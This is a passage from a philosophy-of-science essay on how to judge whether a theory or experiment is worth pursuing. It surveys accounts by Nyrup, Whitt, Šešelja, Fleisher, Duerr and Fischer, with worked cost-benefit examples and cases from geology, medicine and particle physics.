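But if acceptance and pursuit were judged on the same scale, every acceptable theory would be worth pursuing, and the best-supported theory would always be the most worth pursuing. Hilbert's case is a counterexample to both claims. A lower threshold for pursuit would not solve the problem of innovation either. New theories would qualify, but scientists with limited time would still start with the established theory because it ranks highest. To explain why anyone should start with a new theory, we need a standard on which it can score higher.

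One standard for deciding whether to work on a theory is how much we can expect to learn by testing it. An infallible test of a theory with a probability of 0.99 yields 0.08 bits of information on average, while the same test of a theory with a probability of 0.3 yields 0.88 bits. At a probability of 0.01, the figure falls back to 0.08. Nyrup makes the same point without numbers, arguing that we gain as little from testing a hypothesis that has no chance of being false as from testing one that has no chance of being true. Expected information can't be the whole standard, because it doesn't measure how much anyone wants the answer, but it shows that more support for a theory doesn't always give us more reason to work on it.

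Physicists have even continued work on a hypothesis after refuting it. In the late 1980s they tested for a "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of around 100 metres. Some carried on with the experiments even though, by the end of 1990, they regarded the hypothesis as conclusively refuted. Nyrup, drawing on a history by Allan Franklin, explains that the equipment was already running, so further measurements were relatively cheap. They could reveal hidden sources of error and set tighter limits on any other departure from Newton's law. It seems more natural to say that the physicists were by then pursuing those other possibilities, but they had no particular evidence for these either, beyond the fact that the earlier results had not ruled them out.

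Kitcher argued that, for someone working alone, whether a theory is worth pursuing depends closely on how well it is supported, because working on a false theory is likely to lead to more falsehoods. Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false theory will usually show that it is false, which is worth knowing. This reply works well for testing but less well for someone who uses a doubtful theory's methods to solve other problems, as Nyrup allows, because errors in the theory may then pass into the solutions. So a theory's likelihood matters more for some of the activities on Achinstein's list than for others.

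### Kinds of pursuitworthiness

People who disagree about whether something deserves pursuit are often answering different questions. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose a general pattern in which it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if doing so helps to achieve the goals Z. The goals may be epistemic, such as finding out what causes ulcers, or practical, such as curing them. A project can serve one kind of goal well and the other badly.

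Whether a project is worth pursuing also depends on when it is judged. Ex-ante pursuitworthiness is how worthwhile a project is given the information available before the work, while post-hoc pursuitworthiness is how worthwhile the work turned out to be. The two can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Testing for a fifth force may have been a good decision even though no such force turned up. Likewise, the eventual success of the bacterial theory does not prove that Marshall and Warren were right to start working on it. Laudan's rule is still right in that a record of past results helps with the next decision.

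A project is comparatively pursuitworthy if its expected gain, relative to the resources it requires, is better than that of its rivals. It is absolutely pursuitworthy if the gain justifies using those resources. The best of several bad projects is only comparatively pursuitworthy. If a funder has ten good applications but money for one, all ten are absolutely pursuitworthy, and the nine it rejects are not being criticized, since they only lost the comparison.

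What a community should pursue can also differ from what each of its members should pursue. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher who wrote about when to abandon a theory, at one point tried to separate the two. He proposed that individual scientists be free to continue with a failing research programme, while journals would refuse its papers and foundations would refuse to fund it. Nyrup objects that if a failing programme may recover, funders also have a reason to be patient, and that if funders have good reasons to refuse, individuals should take those reasons seriously.

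Šešelja and Straßer's solution is to separate an evaluative stance, the judgement that science would benefit if somebody pursued a theory, from a research directive, an instruction for a particular person to pursue it. A philosopher can think climate research is extremely worthwhile without being trained to do it. Likewise, ten people split between two rival hypotheses can all agree that both are worth pursuing, although each works on only one.

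## Signs of promise in an untested theory

The first people to work on a theory have no record of results to guide them, so they have to find reasons to pursue it in the theory itself or in the state of the field. As Fischer recounts, Ernan McMullin distinguished in 1976 between proven and untested fertility. Proven fertility is the success a theory has had so far, including how well its supporters have dealt with anomalies, the facts it has trouble explaining. Untested fertility is a theory's potential to solve outstanding problems, connect separate areas of research or open up new ones.

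McMullin thought that a theory's proven fertility matters when deciding whether to accept it, and its untested fertility when deciding whether to work on it. A theory with great potential may even be in a worse state now, because it contains so many untested suggestions. Fischer objects that McMullin did not explain what this potential is or how to detect it. He also thinks McMullin separated past and future too sharply, since past success (such as Laudan's rate of progress) is often a useful guide.

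### Whitt's four signs

In *Indices of Theory Promise*, Whitt (1992) observed that scientists often appeal to a theory's promise when they decide what to work on, but that philosophers had said little about how to assess it. Whitt proposed two historical signs of promise and two formal ones.

The historical signs are conceptual viability and empirical fertility, which both require a record, as Laudan's rate of progress does. A theory is conceptually viable if scientists have sharpened its concepts by using them, borrowed ideas from other fields, and explained independent phenomena with it. It is empirically fertile if its solutions have become more accurate and more numerous, and if scientists have extended it to new problems without ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions added only to save a theory from failure.

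The formal signs are features that a theory has now, and they suggest what to do next. One is a good analogy, which carries relations over from a familiar system to an unfamiliar one. Whitt listed four features that make an analogy useful, and Fischer illustrates them with Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the Solar System. The familiar system should be well understood (specificity); physicists could calculate the orbits of planets in detail. Beliefs about it should be well established (validity), as Newton's theory of gravity was. The relations should carry over precisely (clarity). In both systems, a light body revolves around a much heavier one, at a distance much larger than the heavy body's size. Some of the similarities should still be unknown (open-endedness), so that researchers have something left to find out.

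An analogy can be clear even when the numbers don't match, as in the comparison of an atom to the solar system. The Sun is about 333,000 times as heavy as the Earth, while a hydrogen nucleus is only 1,836 times as heavy as its electron. The Earth is about 215 solar radii from the Sun, while the electron is typically some 60,000 nuclear radii from the nucleus.

Physicists learned most from the point where the analogy between the atom and the solar system failed. A planet can circle the Sun for billions of years, but according to the physics of the time, a circling electron would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once. Physicists therefore had to ask what kept the electron in orbit, and Niels Bohr proposed an answer in 1913. On Whitt's account, the analogy is no longer a sign of promise once it stops leading to such questions.

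Rutherford's atom is only a partial example of a theory that showed promise before there was evidence for it. By the time he proposed the nucleus in 1911, his colleagues had found that some particles fired at thin gold foil bounced back, which strongly suggested that atoms contain something small and heavy.

Whitt's other formal sign is an experimental strategy, a way to connect a theory to measurements. Dalton, for example, began calculating atomic weights by assuming that compounds are as simple as possible, which wrongly gave water one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom. Whitt held that a strategy is more promising when varied evidence supports its assumptions. Dalton's strategy was poor by that standard, because little independent evidence supported his rule. Whitt also counted powerful new instruments as a sign of promise, but Fischer points out that this doesn't explain how to recognise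 a powerful instrument.

### Potential coherence and continental drift

Some philosophers hold that beliefs are justified to the extent that they cohere, or fit together. In Laurence BonJour's version, a coherent system is consistent, has many logical connections between its parts, and leaves few anomalies unexplained. New theories usually do badly by this standard. In *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, Šešelja therefore proposes judging them by their potential coherence, using an account she developed with Christian Straßer. She compares a new theory to a painter's sketch of a landscape. The sketch can't compete with finished paintings, but it may already show depth in a way that no earlier painter managed.

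Potential coherence has the same three parts as BonJour's standard, with allowances for youth:

- **Explanatory power.** What matters is whether the theory explains something significant, even if it leaves much else unexplained. An explanation is significant if rival theories have no good explanation of the same facts, or if it solves a standard problem in a new way.
- **Connections.** A few central hypotheses should do most of the explaining, and the theory should link up with others, preferably ones its rivals have failed to connect with.
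- **Consistency.** Contradictions count against a theory, but scientists can tolerate them for a while if it explains enough. Bohr's atom combined classical and quantum principles that contradicted each other, and physicists kept working on it because no other theory predicted the results nearly as well.

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. This could explain why similar fossils turn up on continents separated by an ocean, and why the coastlines and rock structures on either side match. Many geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had sunk. But continental rock is lighter than the rock of the ocean floor, so it was hard to see how a bridge could sink into it. Wegener's explanation was significant in Šešelja's sense because the land bridges created a new problem. It was also unified,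 since one hypothesis explained both the fossils and the rocks.

Wegener's theory of continental drift had connections with physics and seismology (the study of earthquakes), but the strongest objections also came from these fields. Wegener supposed that the continents moved through the ocean floor. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak for this.

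Šešelja deals with such problems by adding a fourth requirement, programmatic character. A theory must come with methods that let work continue despite its known problems and give some prospect of solving them. In the late 1920s the geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity could drive slow currents in the rock beneath the continents and carry them along. After expeditions in the early 1930s, the Dutch geologist Felix Vening Meinesz concluded that such currents must exist. Improvements like these matter to Šešelja because she expects more of a theory as it gets older, so a theory that is still only a sketch after twenty years has lost some of its promise.

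Most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s, when they accepted it on new evidence from the magnetism of ancient rocks (Pellegrini 2019). Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, note that the modern theory, plate tectonics, is quite different from Wegener's. The continents move on plates that usually include some of the ocean floor, rather than ploughing through it. So Jeffreys had good reason to reject Wegener's mechanism, but the theory still deserved work.

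Fischer sees a tension between the requirements, because the more tightly a theory's hypotheses depend on each other, the less room scientists have to change one of them. For example, geologists could replace the mechanism of continental drift and keep the rest of the theory because the evidence from fossils and rocks did not depend on what moved the continents.

### Reasons of the right kind

A programme for further work gives scientists a way to proceed, but it is not evidence that the theory is true. If evidence is the only properly scientific reason, then choosing a theory for its programme may be no more scientific than choosing it for the salary. Fleisher replies that there are also inquisitive reasons, which favour an action because it is likely to promote successful inquiry in the right way.

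Testability is a sign that a theory is worth pursuing, but it barely raises the theory's probability, since most testable theories are false. Fleisher supposes that in 1980 it would have been reasonable to give the bacterial theory of ulcers a probability of about 15%. An infallible test would then have had an 85% chance of refuting the theory, but would have advanced medicine either way. Likewise, an analogy can suggest useful experiments even if the theory behind it is wrong.

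Some inquisitive reasons for pursuing a theory are also evidence against it. Almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory, which suggested that experts thought it unlikely, but also meant that one more researcher could make a large difference. Neglect alone would also be a reason to work on the theory that the Earth is flat, so Fleisher requires a theory to be a live option. The main reason for dismissing the bacterial theory was an influential 1954 study that seemed to show that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. But the study had not used silver staining, which makes bacteria visible under a microscope, and Marshall and Warren had seen bacteria in stomach samples. This weakened the case for dismissing the theory, though it was far from enough to establish it.

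The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like that of Sammy, a scientist who gets slightly more done in the afternoon after a good sandwich. She has to choose between two theories, and the laboratory working on one of them is near her favourite sandwich shop. Being near the shop would promote successful inquiry, but it hardly seems a scientific reason to prefer that theory. Fleisher explains this by the limits of human judgement. If Sammy considered every influence this small, she would never finish deliberating, and if she considered only a few, she would probably give them too much weight. He thinks the standards of inquiry therefore exclude whole classes of weak considerations.

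Fischer points out that this argument excludes the shop only because its effect is small. Suppose everyone at one laboratory lost a quarter of the working day because there was no food nearby. An otherwise identical laboratory with food nearby would get a third more done, and managers would be foolish to ignore that. By Fleisher's own reasoning, having food nearby would then be a reason of the right kind.

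Fischer seems right about this. Fleisher's argument gives Sammy a good reason to leave sandwiches out of her deliberations, but it doesn't show that they differ in kind from other things that help research. It is still odd to call a theory more promising because of a shop, since, as Fischer explains, closing the shop would not make the theory any less interesting. We should distinguish the promise of a theory from the promise of the whole situation in which people would work on it. The whole situation matters when they decide how to spend their time and money.

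That distinction is harder to draw for experiments. If only one existing machine can test a theory, the machine's availability is a fact about the situation, but it may also be the main reason to work on the theory now.

### Particle physics after the Higgs boson

Supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner, had many of the signs described so far. It was general, it might have solved several problems at once, and it fitted the principle of naturalness, which is roughly that a theory should not depend on extremely precise coincidences. As Fischer notes, supporters took this fit as a further reason to pursue supersymmetry. Critics saw a doubtful principle and an unconfirmed theory being used to support each other. Potential coherence cannot settle this dispute, because two mistaken ideas can fit together.

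The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN that found the Higgs boson, has found no sign of supersymmetry. A collider that reaches much higher energies is unlikely to run before the 2070s. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (King 2025) describes how physicists have responded by turning from simple, general theories to ones King calls ugly, because they are complicated, narrow or ad hoc. He argues that such a model is worth pursuing if it offers a possible solution to an existing problem and is either easy to test now or radically new in its approach. The table gives his four examples.

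| Model | Problem it might solve | What makes it ugly | Main reason to pursue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more complicated version of supersymmetry | What dark matter consists of | Many extra particles, and experiments have excluded most versions | Existing LHC data can test it further |
| The relaxion | Why the Higgs boson is so light | Conflicts with standard accounts of the early universe | A new kind of solution |
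| Repulsive gravity | Why the universe's expansion is speeding up | Conflicts with Einstein's theory of gravity | CERN already produced the antimatter to test it |
| Models in which electrons and muons (their heavier relatives) behave differently | An unexpected pattern in particle decays | Each explains little beyond that one pattern | Easy to compare with existing data |

Physicists thought matter and antimatter might repel each other, though few expected it. A team at CERN trapped atoms of antihydrogen, opened the trap at the top and bottom, and counted how many escaped each way. If antimatter falls as ordinary matter does, about 80% should leave through the bottom. In 2023 the team reported that if gravity repelled antimatter with normal strength, the chance of getting its data would be less than 1 in a million billion. Other physicists searched a discarded piece of the LHC's beam pipe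 for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, mainly because the pipe was available.

Peirce advised testing even barely admissible hypotheses when doing so takes few resources. King concludes that plausibility need play little role if a model is easy enough to test, which is slightly too strong. If we rank hypotheses by their probability divided by the resources needed to test them, a test that needs a thousandth of the resources can make up for a probability a thousand times lower, but not for one a million times lower.

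Novelty is a riskier reason to pursue a theory. In standard accounts of the early universe, space grew by a factor of about 2.7 roughly 50 or 60 times in quick succession. The simplest relaxion model requires this to have happened about 10³³ times. Physicists pursued the idea anyway, and some found versions that require less growth. King himself grants that the most novel ideas are probably very unlikely to be true. The best argument for them is that the familiar approaches have had decades of work and now yield little. Peirce made the same argument for putting new money into new fields.

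The fact that many physicists work on an idea is also only weak evidence that it is worth pursuing. Measurements of the decay pattern in the table's last row once differed from the accepted theory by three standard deviations, and the work on it gathered more than 1,300 citations. Chance alone produces a difference that large about once in 370 measurements, and the LHC experiments have made thousands. By 2023 improved analyses agreed with the accepted theory, and the models proposed to explain the difference were no longer needed.

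### Responding to new findings

Another danger is that researchers can revise a theory to escape contrary evidence. In 2018, physicists sampled 25 million combinations of the adjustable quantities in the complicated version of supersymmetry, and only 2,500 were still compatible with the evidence. If searches exclude those too, physicists can add more particles and begin again.

Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, propose that a project is worth pursuing if it responds to developments around it. In their first example, Ptolemy's successors and modern pseudoscientists both put the Earth at the centre of the universe, but only Ptolemy's successors kept revising their astronomy in response to observations. Projects can also respond to other models under development, as epidemiologists do when they assess risks, and to changes in how people use the results. Climate modelling,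 for instance, shapes policies that then create new demands on the models.

Penn and Bauer judge whether a project is still viable by how it responds to established practices, and how promising it is by how it responds to expected developments. They therefore want funders to keep adjusting their support rather than give a single verdict. They also recommend that philosophers work inside scientific projects to make these judgements. That might help, but testing it would require comparing the philosophers' judgements with the scientists' own.

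Responsiveness can't be enough, because adding a particle after every failed search is also a response. By Whitt's condition about ad hoc hypotheses, a revision is a better sign if it leads to a new prediction that could fail than if it only explains why the last search found nothing. Responsiveness also takes time to observe, so it can't help the first person who takes up a theory.

### Simplicity and scope

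According to Fischer, the philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2013 that simplicity, scope and potential explanatory power are good reasons to pursue a theory, while consistency and agreement with the data matter more for accepting it. King's examples seem to contradict this, since physicists pursue models that are neither simple nor broad, but he allows that the simpler of two equally testable models might be preferable. He also wants only some physicists to work on ugly models, and expects the balance to change if someone makes a discovery or builds a new collider.

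Simplicity can stop being a sign of promise once searches have failed to confirm a simple theory. Suppose a simple theory has a probability of 0.3 and a complicated one 0.1, with the other 0.6 left for theories nobody has thought of yet. Researchers run searches that have a 95% chance of confirming the simple theory if it is true but cannot detect anything else. If these searches turn up nothing, the simple theory's probability falls to 0.015/0.715, or about 2%, while the complicated theory's rises to about 14%. The simple theory was three times as likely as its rival and is now about a seventh as likely. Researchers tend to test simple theories early, so those that remain in an old field have often failed many tests already. This does not affect Peirce's argument for incomplexity, which was about how much researchers learn when a simple hypothesis fails.

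A theory's broad scope is valuable when researchers can observe the phenomena it covers. Geologists could check Wegener's hypothesis of continental drift against fossils and rocks they had already collected on several continents. Many of the remaining broad theories in particle physics make their distinctive predictions at energies that no existing machine can reach, so for now a physicist may learn more from a narrow model that the LHC can test.

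## Weighing expected gain against cost

A physicist choosing between a broad theory that no existing machine can test and a narrow one that the LHC can test has to weigh what each would teach against what the work would cost. Philosophers who follow Peirce have proposed doing this by subtraction, so that a project's pursuitworthiness is the knowledge we can expect from it minus its cost. Fischer writes this as

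PW = EEG − C,

where EEG, the expected epistemic gain, is the expected gain in knowledge and C is the cost. Nyrup's version for hypotheses has three kinds of result: the inquirer accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or remains undecided. Peirce had already compared gains with costs in 1879, but for measurements that improve little by little.

### When the less probable hypothesis wins

Suppose hypothesis H has a probability of 0.2. Establishing H would be worth 100, refuting it would be worth 10, and the work costs 20. A rival hypothesis has a probability of 0.6, would be worth 30 if established or 5 if refuted, and costs 15. If the tests never err, the net gains are

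- 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 − 20 = 8 for H, and
- 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 − 15 = 5 for the rival.

H is the better project, although the rival is three times as likely to be true. Ranking the two by probability divided by cost would put the rival first, at 0.04 to H's 0.01, because that ratio leaves out differences in how valuable the answers would be if true.

The value of establishing H depends partly on what H would explain. Many philosophers hold that a hypothesis is more likely to be true if it would explain the facts well, but it is hard to say why good explanations should be true more often than bad ones. Nyrup (2014), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, avoids this problem by arguing that explanatory power is mainly a reason to pursue a hypothesis. If science aims at good explanations, then finding that H would explain more than we thought makes it more valuable to learn whether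 H is true, even if H has not become more probable. If the value of establishing H rose from 100 to 130, its net gain would rise from 8 to 14.

Few tests are certain to give an answer. If both projects had a 1 in 4 chance of ending undecided, with nothing gained, the net gains would fall to 1 for H and 0 for the rival.

Tests can also lead us to the wrong conclusion. Nyrup's thesis therefore distinguishes six outcomes, since the hypothesis may be true or false in each of the three cases. In the table, the work has a 70% chance of leading us to accept H if H is true, and an 80% chance of leading us to reject H if H is false. In either case, there is a 5% chance that we reach the wrong conclusion, which is worth −50.

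| | We accept H | We stay undecided | We reject H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.14 × 100 = 14 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 | 0.01 × −50 = −0.5 |
| H is false | 0.04 × −50 = −2 | 0.12 × 0 = 0 | 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 |

The total is 17.9, which is less than the cost of 20, so H is no longer worth pursuing.

A higher probability can even make a hypothesis less worth pursuing. Suppose establishing H if it is true is worth 100 and refuting it if it is false is worth 10. A test that never gives a wrong answer has a 5% chance of establishing H if it is true and a 90% chance of refuting it if it is false. The test is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 if H is true and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if H is false, so the less probable H is, the more we can expect to gain. Nyrup uses cases like this to make sense of Peirce's remark that "sometimes the very fact that a hypothesis is improbable recommends it". The philosopher Karl Popper thought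 evidence could refute a theory but never justify accepting it. On his view, the test would be worth nothing if H is true, and improbability would always count in a hypothesis's favour.

### Tests that could not change a decision

Decision theorists value a test by its effect on what people do. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing an action after seeing the result, minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

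VOI = Σ p(r) × max EU(a | r) − max EU(a).

Here p(r) is the probability of result r, EU(a | r) is the expected utility of action a once we know that result, and "max" means we take the best action available. If the same action would be best after every result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing.

Suppose a patient has a 0.2 chance of a bacterial infection. An antibiotic would do 100 units of good if the patient has the infection and 10 units of harm if not. Without a test, the doctor should prescribe it, because the expected utility is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. With an infallible test, the doctor would prescribe it only if the patient had the infection, and the expected utility would be 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the test is worth 8. If the antibiotic were harmless, the doctor would prescribe it whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing to the doctor. It would still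 yield 0.72 bits of information, which might interest someone studying how common the infection is. Similarly, an auditor might be deciding whether to release an AI model or hold it back, and the utilities would include the harm each candidate goal could do.

Expected epistemic gain and the value of information differ when knowledge is valuable for its own sake. The discovery of radiation left over from the Big Bang greatly advanced cosmology, but hardly anyone outside the field had a decision that depended on it. The two measures also differ when a decision depends on a fact of no scientific interest. For example, a nurse who checks the label on a bottle may save a life without adding to medical knowledge.

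The two measures become much more similar if we treat accepting, rejecting and staying undecided as the actions, and value them only for the knowledge they bring. Nyrup gives no weight to an outcome that leaves the inquirer's attitude to the hypothesis unchanged. Testing a hypothesis we already accept is therefore worthwhile only if it might change our minds, so new doubts about it are a reason to test it again.

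Before we subtract the cost of a test, the value of information can't be negative, because people can ignore a result they shouldn't trust. But Nyrup's expected gain can be negative. For example, if we already accept a hypothesis that is certain to be true, more work on it could only mislead us.

### Experiments that pay whatever they find

If every possible result of an experiment is valuable enough, we can decide to do it without knowing which result is likely. Suppose an experiment has two possible results, one worth 80 and the other 120. The expected gain is between 80 and 120 whatever their probabilities, so people who disagree about what the experiment will find can still agree to do it if it costs less than 80.

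Isaac Newton's experiment with two prisms came close to this ideal. The prevailing view was that all the rays in white sunlight are alike. Newton spread sunlight into a spectrum with one prism, let part of the spectrum pass through a hole to a second prism, and turned the first prism to change which colour got through. If all the rays were alike, the second prism should have bent them equally. It bent different colours by different amounts, which showed that white light is a mixture, but the opposite result would have been just as informative.

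Physicists made a similar argument in the 1980s for building colliders powerful enough to find the Higgs boson. Without the boson, their theory gave impossible probabilities for some collisions at high energies, so either the boson or something else had to prevent this. A collider that reached those energies would therefore discover one or the other. Fischer quotes the physicist Sally Dawson recalling the belief that the LHC and its planned American competitor "had to find something". Duerr and Fischer call such arguments no-lose theorems.

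The name "no-lose theorem" is misleading, because an experiment with a guaranteed gain of 80 still loses if it costs 90. The guarantee that the Large Hadron Collider would find either the Higgs boson or something in its place also assumes that the detectors could recognise the alternative. The value of a result can also change after the experiment. The 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson confirmed the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, but disappointed physicists who had hoped for signs of something beyond it.

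### How an analogy saves work

A hypothesis is also more pursuitworthy when investigating it takes fewer resources. In *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei* (2020), Nyrup uses this to explain why scientists rely so much on analogies. His example is the liquid drop model, which treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. He argues that the analogy was useful because physicists already understood how to model drops and could transfer that method to nuclei. In his view, the similarity did not also have to make the model more plausible or show that drops and nuclei obey one underlying theory.

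Particles at the surface of a drop have fewer neighbours to attract them than particles inside, so a drop with more surface per particle holds together less tightly. A drop with 27 times as many particles has a third as much surface per particle. Physicists could apply the same reasoning to light and heavy nuclei without inventing a new kind of model.

The analogy transfers what Nyrup calls "understanding-with", the ability to produce explanations with a model. This is different from understanding why something happens, which comes later, if the explanations are right. In our example, an analogy could raise the rival's net gain from 5 to 10 by reducing its cost from 15 to 10. The rival would then be a better project than H, although the probability of each hypothesis would be unchanged.

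An analogy can save work and still have limits. The liquid drop model of the nucleus can't explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable, so physicists had to develop a different model for them.

### Numbers nobody has

Nobody knows how to put a dollar value on an explanation of ulcers. Nyrup at first left costs out of his model because he doubted that we can measure money, time and knowledge on one scale. Fischer points out that some comparisons don't require a common scale. If two projects have the same expected gain, the one that costs less is better, and if they cost the same, the one with the greater expected gain is better. But most real choices are between projects that differ in both.

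We can sometimes choose between two projects without knowing how much gain a unit of cost is worth. Let w be the number of units of gain that we would give up to save one unit of cost. H is then worth 28 − 20w and its rival 20 − 15w. H is better as long as w is less than 1.6, and neither is worth pursuing once w is above 1.4, so H is the better choice whenever either is worth pursuing. The same is true of any two projects if one has both the greater expected gain and the greater gain per unit of cost. We then need w only to decide whether to pursue either project.

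Dividing gain by cost avoids the exchange rate, but Nyrup notes that it goes wrong when a project is likely to mislead. A project with an expected gain of −4 scores −2 if it costs 2, but −0.5 if it costs 8, so raising its cost improves its score. He suggests instead that we treat the budget as fixed and choose the set of projects that yields the most knowledge within it. Suppose a small project costs 2 and has an expected gain of 6. Its ratio is 3 and H's is 1.4, but with 20 units to spend we should still choose H, because it yields 28, while the small project and the rival together yield 26. With 22 units, we should choose H and the small project.

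A fixed budget doesn't help if we can't list the possible results. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, nobody could have included them in an estimate of what his equipment was worth. Peirce also advised considering what happens when a hypothesis breaks down, and Nyrup's model leaves out much of what he meant by this. Niels Bohr did not think his first model of the atom was very likely to be true, but he hoped the approach would lead to better ones. To include that hope in Nyrup's model, we would have to assign values and probabilities to theories nobody had yet thought of.

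People also disagree about the probabilities and values they do assign. If one evaluator gives H a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.2, its net gain falls from 8 to 3.5, and the rival becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate the probability of a new theory precisely enough to rule out such a small difference. These calculations are therefore more useful for finding which disagreements affect the choice than for settling them.

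### Judging by theoretical virtues

Duerr and Fischer still compare gains with costs, but without numbers. They propose judging both by a theory's virtues, the qualities that make it a good theory. The prospect of accurate predictions, deep explanations or connections between separate subjects indicates a large gain. Simplicity, familiarity and useful analogies indicate that the theory will take less effort to develop. They call this the virtue-economic account.

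They also give an example of how Laudan's rate-of-progress criterion undervalues neglected theories. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, made little progress between about 1925 and 1955, when few physicists worked on it, but it flourished after more people took it up.

The ideal evaluator is a scientist who knows all the relevant science, wants only to advance it, and reasons perfectly. We should trust real evaluators in proportion to how closely they approach this ideal. Evaluators have to rank the virtues of theories, and they must check the ranking against theories they regard as great achievements and against their general views about science. Suppose an evaluator ranks simplicity above everything else but most admires a theory that explains a great deal in a complicated way. They must then lower simplicity in the ranking, reconsider the theory, or revise their idea of what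 science is for. They continue until all three fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

Two careful evaluators may still disagree. Einstein and Bohr both recognised that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions, but Einstein thought it fitted badly with the rest of physics. People can also understand the same virtue, such as simplicity, differently. Copernicus's astronomy explained the general pattern of the planets' motions more simply than Ptolemy's, but calculating their exact positions was about equally hard in both. Duerr and Fischer accept such disagreements as rational and think they do less harm when scientists choose which theories to pursue than when they choose which to accept, since scientists can work on several theories at once.

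Their account reasonably describes what a good referee does, and it replaces false precision with an open judgement. Its weak point is the check against great achievements. Evaluators know those theories after decades of improvement, but they have to judge new theories that are still rough. Many failed theories may also have seemed simple and powerful when they were new. To learn which virtues indicate promise, evaluators would have to compare how successful and failed theories looked at the start, because consistency alone can't show that a ranking is right.

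### Obligations and prohibitions

Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa (2022) base their model of which questions to pursue on criticism instead of calculation. As Fischer describes it, scientists are open to criticism if they neglect a question they ought to pursue, or pursue one they ought to leave alone. An obligation means that some scientists who are able to pursue a question should do so if it has a certain feature. In a pandemic, for example, some of the people who know how to develop vaccines ought to work on one. A prohibition means that no scientist should pursue a question that has a certain defect. For example, no one should do an experiment that makes animals suffer unnecessarily.

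These norms are defeasible (stronger reasons can override them). Fischer objects that this doesn't settle the hardest part, deciding which norm is stronger when two conflict. If the only way to develop a vaccine involves harming animals, for example, an obligation conflicts with a prohibition. The norms also leave many choices open, since an obligation to help fight a pandemic doesn't determine which of twenty possible vaccines to study. Duerr and Fischer add that scientists' abilities matter only through their effect on costs. If nobody can yet answer a question, we have to ask what it would cost to acquire the skills to answer it.

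If two experiments would teach as much but only one causes suffering, the other ranks higher in an economic model because it offers the same gain at a lower cost. But when the suffering is necessary, treating it as one more cost means that a large enough gain could justify any amount of it. People who find that unacceptable can first prohibit some projects, then compare gains and costs among the rest. They would still have to decide which prohibitions a pandemic could override.

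### Appraising experiments

All of this concerns hypotheses and theories, but most of the money goes on experiments. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that the value of an experiment is not the same as the value of the question it answers. Researchers can usually investigate a question in several ways that differ in cost and in how conclusive the results are, so agreeing on the question doesn't settle which experiment to do.

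One facility can also serve many questions. Suppose a machine costs 100 and could help with five questions, each with an expected gain of 30. If we count only one question, building the machine seems to lose 70. The five questions together have an expected gain of 150, so the machine is worth building.

Fischer adds, more tentatively, that existing equipment can suggest new questions, because scientists with a well-tested machine can ask what else it could do. But they still have to find a new use for it.

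Physicists already compare proposed colliders largely without considering which questions they would answer. In 2023 an American task force assessed 25 of them by the energy and rate of their collisions, how ready the technology was, and what they would cost, which it estimated with a 30-parameter model. The task force used collision energy as a rough measure of what physicists might learn.

Fischer has since proposed general criteria for judging experiments. Meeting the first four in the table increases the expected gain, and meeting the last two reduces the cost.

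| Feature | Why it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | Separates the phenomenon from background noise | Measuring the background independently and subtracting it |
| Precision | Makes each result more informative | Measuring the muon's magnetism to 127 parts per billion |
| Directness | Depends on fewer doubtful assumptions | Detecting neutrinos, particles that reach us from the Sun's centre almost undisturbed |
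| Broad sensitivity | Reveals more about a phenomenon and allows surprises | Discovering pulsars in 1967 with unusually fast recorders on a radio telescope |
| Simplicity | Makes equipment cheaper to build and run | Measuring the electron's magnetism with a device the size of a small car |
| Continuity | Reuses skills, equipment and organisation | Building the LHC in the tunnel of an earlier collider |

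Fischer's evidence for continuity again comes from Myers, who also compared two colliders that competed from 1989. The Stanford Linear Collider was the first of its kind and struggled to produce enough collisions. CERN's circular LEP, which used a familiar design, soon overtook it. This evidence is limited because Myers had worked on LEP himself and one contest can't show that familiar designs are generally better. A preference for familiar designs also doesn't account for the need to build the first machine of each kind.

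The criteria also conflict. Shielding an experiment to get a clearer signal usually makes it more complicated and expensive. The muon experiment was extremely precise but was built to measure a single quantity. Precision and a clear signal matter most when scientists are testing a definite hypothesis, while breadth matters more when exploring.

The debate over CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider depends partly on this difference. The collider would occupy a tunnel 91 kilometres around, cost at least $30 billion and take about 70 years from preparation to the end of operation. It would first collide electrons with positrons (their antimatter counterparts) and later, after conversion, protons with protons at much higher energies. Some critics object that, unlike the LHC, it has no clear hypothesis to test. The philosopher Michela Massimi replies that physicists also explore what is possible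 by ruling possibilities out. Fischer agrees that this can justify an experiment, and he considers it an advantage that the tunnel would be reused for several purposes. But he does not conclude that CERN should build the collider, because new discoveries will raise questions that nobody can foresee, and a 70-year programme would tie up money that could help to answer them.

The criteria work best for comparing experiments that address the same question. The device that measures the electron's magnetism is much simpler than a collider, but its simplicity is no reason to prefer it, because the two are used to study different things. To choose between them, physicists would have to judge whether they expect to learn more from precise measurements at low energies or from collisions at high ones. Fischer thinks it may be impossible to meaningfully compare what experiments in widely different fields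 would add to knowledge, even when they compete for the same funding.

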